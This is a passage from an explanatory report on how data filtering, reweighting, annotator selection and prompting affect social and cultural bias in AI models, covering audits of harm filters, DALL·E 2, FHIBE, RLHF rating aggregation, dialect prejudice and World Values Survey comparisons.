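| Toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as the model | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier, pages popular on Reddit as the model | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The blocklist removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men. This is partly because the Western women that it and the other harm filters removed were most often pornographic actors, an occupation that was not among the most common for Western women in the full sample. The blocklist had little effect on the overall balance of the text, and most of the imbalance existed before any filtering. Women made up 21.5 percent of all mentions before the blocklist and a calculated 21.2 percent after it.

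The quality classifiers removed text about men more often than text about women, but they were poor at removing abuse, which can appear in well-written pages. The classifier that used Reddit's popular pages deleted 45 percent of all sentences but kept 69 percent of those the other filters had marked as harmful.

The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues extends the comparison to transgender people and to regions of the world. It tested two blocklists and two toxicity classifiers on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four had flagged. Of these sentences, the sexual blocklist had flagged 77 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth. It had flagged 61 percent of those that mentioned women, 47 percent for men, and 99 percent for Central Americans.

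The audit's percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged. They therefore don't show that the blocklist deletes three quarters of everything written about transgender people, or even that it deletes such sentences at a higher rate overall. Suppose a blocklist flags 3 in every 100 sentences about each of two groups, and other filters flag another 3 in every 100 about the second group only. The blocklist then accounts for all the flags in the first group and half of those in the second, although it treats both alike. This may be happening here, since the list of racist and misogynist words flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people. The evidence for a higher rate is stronger for women, because the 2025 study counted all mentions and found the same pattern.

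For the audit, two linguistics students also reviewed 500 sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged. One such sentence came from criticism that described a drag queen as a stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera. Another, flagged by a toxicity classifier, explained how doctors examine a wart. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the figure would probably be lower for a random sample of deletions. The students also did not always agree about what counts as harm. They wanted 41 sentences removed for treating sex workers as commodities, but 22 similar ones kept because sex workers might otherwise disappear from the record.

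Outsiders can test only the filters that developers publish. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that disclosure had declined. They found only a generic description of filtering in Google's report on its Gemma models, and no mention of filtering for harmful content in the reports on Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3. Neither of the two studies trained a model on the filtered text, so they measure what the filters remove, not how a model would behave without it.

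### Reweighting what is left

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) gives an unusually clear example of a filter making a model more biased, though OpenAI has long since replaced that image generator. The company removed violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images, and trained models on both the filtered and unfiltered data. When its engineers asked for "a ceo", the model trained on the unfiltered images drew more men than women, while the model trained on the filtered images drew almost only men.

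To find out why, the engineers counted words in the captions. Filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent but of "man" by only 6 percent. OpenAI suggested that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often, and that the filter itself might be biased. It repeated both explanations the following year in the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

The remedy was to give the remaining pictures more weight during training where the filter had removed too many. In OpenAI's example, the filter removes half of 100 cat photographs and three quarters of 100 dog photographs. A model trained on the remaining 50 cats and 25 dogs will tend to draw two cats for every dog. Counting each dog photograph twice during training restores the balance.

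With real images nobody knows in advance which kinds the filter has removed too often. The engineers therefore trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, showing it equal numbers from each. The weight of a picture is

weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier estimates a 0.8 chance that a picture came from the unfiltered collection, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the example, dogs are half of the unfiltered collection and a third of the filtered one, so a dog's weight is (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5. A cat's is (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75. The 25 dogs then count as 37.5 pictures, and so do the 50 cats. The engineers deliberately kept the classifier simple because they wanted it to recognize only broad categories of picture, and a very good one might have learned exactly what the filter removes.

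After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1 percent of their original values, and the model's pictures looked much more like those of the unfiltered model. OpenAI did not publish a count of the men and women in the pictures. It aimed only to undo the damage from its own filter. The unfiltered model already tended to show bosses as men, and a perfect reweighting of this kind would restore that tendency exactly. An engineer could aim for equal numbers of men and women instead, but would then have to decide the right balance for every occupation.

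Reweighting also can't add examples that are missing from the collection. If it contains three photographs of elderly Kenyan women, an engineer can count each one a hundred times, but the model will still be training on only three different photographs of them.

### Collecting new images with consent

The remaining option is to collect better examples, as Sony AI did for photographs of people. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. About 45 percent of the pictures come from Africa and 41 percent from Asia and Oceania. Older collections lean heavily towards North America and Europe, and their makers mostly took the pictures from the web without asking permission. Makers of several such collections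 have since withdrawn them or, as with ImageNet, deleted pictures of people.

FHIBE's participants sent in photographs of themselves and agreed to let them be used to test AI. They stated their own pronouns, age and ancestry, whereas earlier researchers had often guessed race and gender from a face. They were paid a median of 12 times the local minimum wage, and they can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony AI has promised to replace withdrawn pictures where it can. Software painted over bystanders and number plates, and a person then checked every picture.

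Sony AI collected 28,703 images and kept 10,318. Collection cost nearly $308,500, or $10.75 an image, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was about $74 per image kept, excluding the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who spent at least part of their time on the project over two to three years. DALL·E 2 was trained on hundreds of millions of images, and collecting one hundred million at $10.75 each would cost more than $1 billion.

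For this reason FHIBE is a test set, which can reveal bias in a model but not remove it. Xiang and colleagues used it on a range of existing systems, and its detailed labels often helped them explain differences in accuracy between groups as well as measure them. Programs that check whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use "she". The researchers traced this to hairstyles, which varied more in this group. A developer could therefore make the program less sensitive to hair instead of gathering more photographs of women. This would partly answer Powles and Nissenbaum's worry that fixing facial recognition means putting more of the affected people under surveillance.

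The labels also helped with a contradiction. Programs that detect people did better with darker skin on FHIBE, but better with lighter skin on FACET, an older collection. For one of these programs, the researchers looked only at pictures in which most of the body was visible, and found no significant difference between skin tones. An engineer who ignored poses could have tried to correct a skin-tone bias in either direction, depending on the dataset.

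Xiang and colleagues also tested two general models that link pictures with words. When choosing between gendered and neutral descriptions of a picture, CLIP picked a neutral one for 69 percent of people who use "he" and 38 percent of people who use "she", as if it treated men as the default. When the researchers asked BLIP-2 why someone was likeable, it sometimes answered "because she is a woman". When they asked what crime someone had committed, which the photographs could not show, it gave offensive answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

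FHIBE has gaps despite the care taken in collecting it. Dividing it by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone together gives 1,234 groups, half of which contain nine pictures or fewer. People who photograph themselves also tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Many programs scored better on FHIBE than on pictures from the web, so these scores may understate how often the programs fail elsewhere.

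### Whether the bias is gone or hidden

The best-known objection to corrections of this kind comes from Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They studied word vectors, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers had measured the gender bias of a word w by how far it lies along the line from "she" to "he":

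bias(w) = w · (he − she)

One team removed the gender component from the vectors of words that should be neutral. Another changed the training so that most of the gender information ended up in a single number, which users could leave out. Both methods substantially reduced the bias as measured by the formula.

An invented example with three numbers per word shows what can go wrong. Let the first number be the word's position on the gender line:

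- nurse: (−0.6, 0.7, 0.3)
- receptionist: (−0.5, 0.8, 0.3)
- engineer: (0.6, −0.7, 0.4)

The correction sets the first number to zero for all three words. "Nurse" and "receptionist" are still close to each other and far from "engineer", because the other two numbers haven't changed.

Gonen and Goldberg found this on a large scale. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men and the 500 that had leaned most towards women, and had a program sort them into two clusters by similarity alone. With the first team's corrected vectors, the clusters matched the old gender lean for 92.5 percent of the words, down from 99.9 percent before the correction. With the second team's, the figure fell from 100 percent to 85.6 percent. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the old lean of 4,000 others. It was right 89 percent of the time with the first team's corrected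 vectors and 97 percent with the second team's. A program that screens résumés could use the same clusters to favour men even if the word "he" never appeared in a résumé.

Neither team had curated any data, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to swapping or filtering. But the football and netball example from the previous section shows that swapping can fail in the same way. Suppose the engineer copies all 200 hiring records and reverses the gender in each copy. Gender is now unrelated to the hiring decision in the data. But every copy keeps its sport and its hiring decision, so footballers still have the higher hiring rate. The model will again choose 90 men and 20 women from the new applicants, as it did when the engineer deleted the gender column.

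The recent swapping studies measure probabilities and benchmark scores rather than clusters, so they can't show whether the hidden associations survive. The best recent evidence is indirect and comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared several corrections on models with up to eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. (The smaller version of BERT has 110 million.) One correction was a form of counterfactual training on StereoSet's own sentences that contradict stereotypes. On Llama3-8B it lowered the StereoSet gender score from 75 to 69, so most of the bias remained. The same training lowered the CrowS-Pairs gender score from 60 to 40, which is an overcorrection by that test, because the model now more often rated the sentence that contradicted the stereotype as more likely.

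The result for religion was similar on the larger of two GPT-2 models. The StereoSet score fell from 62 to 52, close to the ideal, while the CrowS-Pairs score stayed at 71. The two tests cover different stereotypes and define some groups differently, which explains part of the disagreement. But both scores should have changed if the training had removed a general association between religion and certain traits, so it seems more likely that the model learned to answer one kind of question.

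Liu and colleagues also found signs that the bias forms early. They trained their own correction on the basic version of Llama3-8B, then applied it to the version further trained to follow instructions, whose gender score fell from 68 to 52 without any new training. They conclude that both versions share biased associations that the model acquires in its first and longest stage of training, and that ordinary later training leaves these in place. If so, adding a few thousand balanced sentences at the end is a weak remedy. Curation would have to cover the original training text, which is the most expensive to curate and which developers disclose the least about.

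All the language models in these experiments are small by current standards, and the scores come from single sentences. Parihar and colleagues came closest to a practical decision with Bias in Bios, a test in which a model reads a person's online biography and predicts their occupation. The test measures the gap between men and women in how often the model predicts correctly. Their improved swapping did about as well as plain swapping on this test, although it had done better on most of the sentence benchmarks. No employer used the predictions to hire or reject anyone. None of these studies tested whether curated data changes who gets an interview, which would require training two versions of a hiring tool, one on the curated data and one on the original, and following the same applicants through both.

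## Surveys and rating studies of whose judgement a model learns

Much of the data that developers curate includes annotators' judgements, such as which comments are abusive or which of two answers is better. These judgements depend on the annotators' opinions, so a developer can change a model's behaviour by having different people annotate the same text.

### How ratings become a training signal

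After learning to predict text, a chatbot usually goes through human feedback training, which adjusts it to give the answers annotators prefer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the simplest version into four steps (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning with human feedback):

1. Annotators rank several possible answers to the same request by some standard, such as which is less harmful.
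2. If several annotators ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote.
3. A second program, called the reward model, learns from the combined rankings how to score any answer.
4. Further training adjusts the chatbot so that it gives high-scoring answers more often.

A minority view can disappear at step 2 and again at step 4. Suppose ten annotators compare joke A, which makes fun of a regional accent, with joke B, which is about the weather. Seven prefer A, while the three who come from the region prefer B. The developer takes a majority vote and records that A is better, as if all ten had agreed. If the same people split the same way over 1,000 pairs of jokes, the three never change the result. Averaging scores has a similar effect. If the seven rate joke A's offensiveness at 10 out of 100 and the three rate it at 90, the average is 34, which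 is a mild score that none of the annotators gave.

The developer could keep all ten votes instead. Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) set out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. It turns the difference between two scores, r(A) and r(B), into the chance that an annotator prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

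A split of seven to three gives a difference of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The reward model now reflects the disagreement, but step 4 still pushes the chatbot towards the higher score. The only brake is a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and the developer sets the strength of that penalty, β. If the chatbot was equally likely to tell either joke beforehand, and the training works perfectly, the odds of A over B become

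(7/3)^(1/β)

The odds are 7 to 3 when β = 1, the same as the votes, but about 4,800 to 1 when β = 0.1. Keeping every vote therefore helps the minority only if later training preserves the split.

Whether the developer has wronged the three annotators who objected depends on what annotators are for, and Coyne describes several possibilities. Annotators may be standing in for a developer who has no time to judge every joke, in which case the developer can overrule all ten, because the aim is to reproduce company policy. They may also be supplying evidence. The majority view of competent people is a sensible guide to whether an answer is true. But a developer who wants to know what the community finds offensive needs to know that 30 percent object, and a majority label omits this.

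In the remaining role Coyne considers, annotators have the authority to decide how the chatbot behaves, like a small legislature. They would then have to be representative of the public. Majority rule is also easier to defend when the losers of one vote can win others, but the three annotators in the example never win. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role for each.

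Annotators often disagree. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two public preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples. Annotation error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

### Dialect, belief and the label "offensive"

Some of the clearest evidence that annotators can pass on a bias comes from older work on detecting abusive posts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) took two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers and used a program to estimate which tweets were in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, and which were in English more typical of white users. They then trained a classifier on each collection and counted how often it wrongly flagged tweets.

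| Training collection and label | African American English, wrongly flagged | White-aligned English, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| About 100,000 tweets, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

"Wrongly" here means contrary to the crowdworkers' labels, so these errors come on top of any the crowdworkers made. On the smaller collection, the classifier was more accurate overall for African American English, at 94.3 percent against 87.5 percent. Since it misclassified 46 percent of the non-offensive tweets, it could be that accurate only if the crowdworkers had labelled nearly nine in ten of the dialect tweets offensive, or more. The tweets in that collection were found by searching for terms from a hate speech database, which may explain part of the imbalance. But *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya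 and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

Sap and colleagues also tested a simple correction. They asked new crowdworkers to judge 1,351 tweets, with five judgements for each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third received a prompt to consider the author's likely race. Crowdworkers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5 percent of cases with no extra information, 33.1 percent with the dialect and 30.1 percent with the prompt about race. Only the prompt about race significantly changed how often they said such a tweet offended them personally, lowering the share from 26.9 to 18.0 percent.

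A sentence or two of context reduced the number of "offensive" labels by roughly a quarter. The study had no independent standard of offensiveness to show that the new labels were better, and the crowdworkers, three quarters of whom were white, may have been trying not to appear prejudiced. Sap and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether those labels would change a model.

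Two years later, in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how labels vary with the annotator. They had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The beliefs therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings. The annotators' race mattered much less, with Black annotators rating these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white annotators 3.59.

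A developer who recruits annotators by race alone would therefore miss most of what divides them. Conservative annotators and those with higher scores for racist beliefs were also more likely to find African American English offensive. In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, people with higher scores for racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. On these posts, scores from Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, Alphabet, were closer to the ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs than to those of people who scored low.

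These detectors are several generations old, although researchers have since found covert bias against the dialect in chatbots trained with human feedback. The finding about annotators is less dated, because any label that depends on opinion will vary with the opinions of the people a developer hires.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Representing a minority view fairly requires that the annotator has a view. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for annotators who had judged the same thing twice. One had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two wordings of the same request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

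The reactor requests come from PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rate how harmful requests are. In 16.7 percent of cases where the same annotator rated two requests with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so the inconsistencies did not cancel out over many ratings, as random ones would. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of the requests.

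Removing a few annotators can reverse the majority label. Suppose six of ten annotators call a request harmless and four call it harmful. If a routine quality check leads the developer to drop three of the six for inconsistency, "harmful" wins by four votes to three, and the model learns to refuse the request.

The new verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who rates every dangerous request at 100 is consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can vary more, so some of the 13 points could come from how people use the scale. The measure of inconsistency also uses only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model. They found that demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't fix the problem by avoiding particular groups.

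Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could also cause shared error by pushing a whole workforce's ratings in one direction. They propose tests of this but have no data yet.

### What developers disclose about their annotators

An outsider would need to know who the annotators were to judge whose opinions a commercial model has learned. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The two most informative papers on the annotators' backgrounds date from 2022. OpenAI described about 40 contractors, of whom 53 percent were in Southeast Asia and 17 percent in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and about 90 percent had a degree. Anthropic's annotators all lived in the United States, and 68 percent were white.

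Neither company published comparable figures for its later models. In 2023 Meta explained how it had screened the annotators who wrote example answers for Llama 2, but did not say how many it had hired or who they were. Xu and colleagues write that major developers "virtually stopped" reporting annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022.

Secrecy may not be the only reason, because companies may also have fewer human annotators to describe. Chalkidis points out that they increasingly use other models to produce the training data and ratings. The question of whose judgement counts remains, because somebody chose the rating model's instructions, and that model may itself have learned from human ratings.

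Disclosure has declined more generally. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes to the criteria and the list of companies account for some of the drop, but most companies scored in both years also did worse.

Academic researchers report more about their annotators, but often leave out the details that matter here. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported the recruitment method for 90 percent of the tasks, but the annotators' language proficiency for only 24 percent and their training for only 19 percent. Reporting improved between 2018 and 2025, but more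 slowly after 2022.

### Placing a model on a map of national values

Outsiders who can't see the annotators can still compare a finished model's answers with those of real populations. The usual benchmark is the World Values Survey, in which representative samples from 120 countries and territories answer the same questions about religion, family, politics and trust. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) combines it with a similar European survey and uses ten questions that political scientists already use to map national values. These include how important God is in the respondent's life and whether homosexuality and abortion are ever justifiable.

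A statistical procedure compresses the ten answers into two coordinates. The horizontal one runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress well-being and tolerance. The vertical one runs from traditional to secular values. Tao and colleagues told each model to respond as an average human being, put the ten questions to it and placed its answers on the same map. The measure of cultural bias is the straight-line distance between the model and a country:

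d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

A model at (3.35, 0.50) and a country at (0.95, −1.30) are 2.4 units apart horizontally and 1.8 vertically, so the distance between them is d = √(5.76 + 3.24) = 3.

Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories. All five models were closest to English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o was closest to Finland and furthest from Jordan, Libya and Ghana. The researchers then tried a correction that any user could make, telling the model it was an average person born and living in a particular country.

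| Country or territory | GPT-4o's distance, no country named | Distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country in the prompt brought GPT-4o's answers closer to local ones for 71 percent of the countries and territories, and GPT-4-turbo's for 81 percent. For the rest, it made no difference or moved the answers further away. The Finnish result is an overcorrection, because the model's default answers were already close to those of Finns and asking it to answer as a Finn moved them away.

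According to Tao and colleagues, evidence from 14 countries and languages indicates that asking a model questions in the local language doesn't reliably produce answers that reflect local values. Training on local text can help, but few organizations can afford it.

OpenAI has since replaced all five models. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on five newer models that anyone can download, including Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and reported that the earlier findings still held. They also had a program search for prompts that reduced the distance, and these did better than handwritten ones in most settings. Eren and colleagues say the method still needs testing on practical work such as summarizing documents.

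A second replication raises doubts about the measurement. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small Chinese ones. Two refused to answer some of the questions, and the other ten landed in the self-expression half of the map. But when the researchers changed the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative, one model moved by only 0.1 units and another by 2.4, nearly three times the average benefit of naming a country in Tao's study.

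For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

In 49 of 117 cases the ratio was above 1, meaning noise was larger than the typical difference between models. This is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is more Finnish than another, but a weaker reason to doubt the Western lean that the models share. If all 12 gave identical Western answers, the variation between models would be zero, and any noise would make them fail the test.

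Tao and colleagues also warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in conversation. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, an April 2026 audit, came closer to ordinary use by asking models for advice on ten personal dilemmas. It covered ten countries and seven languages and compared the advice from versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 with World Values Survey results. All three models gave advice that was more individualist than the survey results, and the gap was largest for Nigeria, at more than twice the average. Stating the user's country changed the advice from every model. Using the local language moved Claude towards collectivism and Gemini towards individualism, and had no effect on GPT-5.4.

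### Corrections made with wider participation

The obvious remedy for too narrow a group of annotators is to ask more people, and four projects have tried this in different ways.

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is a dataset of about 8,000 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. It includes representative samples for the United States and Britain. It also links each person's ratings to their background and stated views, so researchers can see who preferred which answer. The project supplied this data but did not use it to correct a model.

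A wide range of participants doesn't guarantee reliable ratings, either. The person who gave three different scores to the same greeting was a PRISM participant. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair rated by a single person, and found that the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of the pairs. They found people contradicted themselves on political and moral questions as well as on small talk, though often for a better reason. One participant rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.

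For Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues (2024) invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They turned the popular ones into a "constitution", a written list of principles that guides training, and compared a model trained on it with one trained on a constitution that Anthropic had written. The public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories of BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics and had similar political leanings. Chalkidis adds that the public's model was more responsive on contentious topics.

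This is the only one of the four projects to report a drop in a trained model's social bias, but that doesn't show that participation caused the drop. The project compared two lists of principles, and an employee could have written the public's list alone. The vote gives other people a reason to accept the list. Since every participant was American, the result is also not evidence about cultural bias. The project may have had a small lasting effect. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution, and Chalkidis thinks the principle most likely came from this project. However, Chalkidis found no major developer that had made public participation a regular part of training.

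For Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. Recruiting more annotators won't capture this variation if the answers they choose between all express the same values. For example, if four answers about an arranged marriage all advise an annotator in India to follow her heart, her choice may reveal which style she likes, but not that she would have put her family first. Zhang and colleagues therefore prompted a model to produce answers that differed in their values, and showed that training methods could then learn more of the variation between people. They released almost 200,000 comparisons collected this way. The dataset covers only five countries, and its release doesn't show that any Meta product has changed.

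SHADES (Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) collects stereotypes rather than preferences. Speakers of 16 languages contributed stereotypes familiar in their own regions and translated them into the other languages. Like Sony AI's photograph collection, the dataset can reveal bias but doesn't remove it. Researchers can use it to test whether a model repeats a prejudice that an English benchmark would never include, or repeats it more readily in one language than another. The models tested reflected stereotypes in every language, some much more strongly than others.

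### Averages, individuals and local prejudice

One objection to mapping values by country is that a country has no single opinion. Suppose half of a country's people say divorce is never justifiable (a score of 1) and half say it always is (a score of 10). The average is 5.5, so a model that answers 5 or 6 nearly matches the average but agrees with no one in the country. Telling a model to answer as an average Jordanian may also lead it to treat all Jordanians alike. The April 2026 audit found a similar problem for Japan, the only country where the advice was too collectivist. The audit's explanation is that the models reproduced a traditional stereotype of the Japanese instead of the values Japanese people report today.

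Defenders of national averages can reply that an uncorrected model isn't neutral. It gives a user in Amman answers close to the average Finn's, which suit even fewer Jordanians. That is a fair reason to use national averages to detect cultural bias, but a poor reason to use them to decide what to tell a particular person. For that, what users say about themselves is a better guide than their nationality. Developers could also compare the full distribution of a model's answers with the population's, so that an evenly divided country is no longer treated as if its people held moderate views.

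The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that matching local opinion can mean matching local prejudice. Two of the ten questions on the map are about homosexuality and abortion, so in a country where most people condemn gay relationships, a model can move closer to that country on the map by condemning them too. This would reduce its cultural bias but increase its social bias. Eren and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which models that were less Western in outlook gave more varied answers but were also more likely to contradict human rights principles. In the April 2026 audit, the gap between the models and local values was widest for dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and a model that closed it completely would sometimes tell women to defer to their husbands.

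This is a problem in the United States too, not only in countries far from the models' makers. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of Americans with racist beliefs better than those of other Americans, so the scores also agreed with some local opinion.

Some of the conflict disappears if developers separate describing an opinion from acting on it. A chatbot can tell a user that most people in a country disapprove of divorce, and help her prepare for her family's reaction, without advising her to stay married. It can also adopt local customs on weddings, food or forms of address without treating anyone unequally. Coyne's advice to split annotation into separate questions would allow this, because local annotators could decide what is polite while a fixed rule forbids unequal treatment.

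Someone still has to write the fixed rule. Anthropic drew part of Claude's constitution from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on the grounds that people from different legal and cultural backgrounds drafted it and that all 193 member states have ratified it at least in part. A company in San Francisco still chose the document and decides what it means in a given conversation. But letting the local majority decide is also a choice, and it can silence people who live there. Under a national average, women who object to a custom have no more say than the three annotators had over the joke about their accent.

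## Tests of models trained or told to avoid bias

Developers can try to make a model follow a rule against unequal treatment in two ways. They can train it further, usually with human feedback, until it refuses to repeat stereotypes, or they can put the rule in the prompt, the text the model receives with each request. For example, a prompt might tell the model to ignore race and gender when it screens job applicants. An employer who rents a model from someone else can usually change only the prompt. Both methods do well on simple tests and worse on harder ones.

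### One résumé, two names

The standard check is a paired test. A tester gives the model two inputs that differ only in one detail that indicates a group, such as a name, pronoun or dialect, and compares the outputs. Mullainathan's experiment with fictitious résumés applied the same idea to employers. An employer would notice the same résumé under two names, but a model can read each copy in a separate session, with no record of the other.

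Suppose a tester submits 100 résumés twice, once with a name common among Black Americans and once with a name common among white Americans:

- 45 get an interview under both names
- 40 get one under neither name
- 12 get one only under the Black name
- 3 get one only under the white name

The interview rates are 57 and 48 percent, a gap of nine points. If the name made no difference and each of the 15 changed results were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen about 4 percent of the time. This is fair but not overwhelming evidence of bias. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. If ten résumés had succeeded only under the Black name and ten only under the white one, the two rates would be equal even though 20 results changed with the name. Models sometimes give different answers to the same input, so the tester should also submit some résumés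 twice under the same name and count how many results change.

The tester must decide how openly to indicate the group. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a program that writes test questions in two versions, one that names the group and one that only hints at it, for example through a first name. A model can show no overt bias, which appears when the prompt names the group, and still show covert bias, which appears only in response to a hint.

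### Racism that appears only with dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, used dialect to hint at a speaker's race. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standardized American English. In one pair, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". Neither version mentioned race. They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with "lazy", "brilliant" or another adjective. Tests on tweets that were not translations of each other gave similar results.

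The 12 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When the prompt mentioned African Americans, the adjectives GPT-4 associated with them most strongly were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt contained only the dialect, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Further tests suggested that a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar could not explain the result.

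Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback training by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with its successor, GPT-3.5. The table gives the average favourability of each model's top adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Model | Prompt names African Americans | Prompt contains only the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no human feedback training | −0.22 | −1.15 |
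| GPT-3.5, with human feedback training | 1.05 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes became much more favourable, while the covert ones did not change significantly, so the gap between them grew from 0.9 to 2.1. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback training. Hofmann and colleagues plausibly suggest that the covert stereotypes remained because filters and annotators remove the racism people recognize, and most people don't recognize prejudice about dialect as racism. Sap's studies of "offensive" tweets found that some annotators share this prejudice. Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice.

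The prejudice also affected decisions. The researchers asked models to judge imaginary defendants based only on a tweet each defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7 percent of those who wrote in African American English and 62.1 percent of those who wrote in standardized English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 percent of the African American English writers and 22.8 percent of the standardized English writers. The experiment shows that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but it does not measure how often this would happen in practice, since no court decides cases this way.

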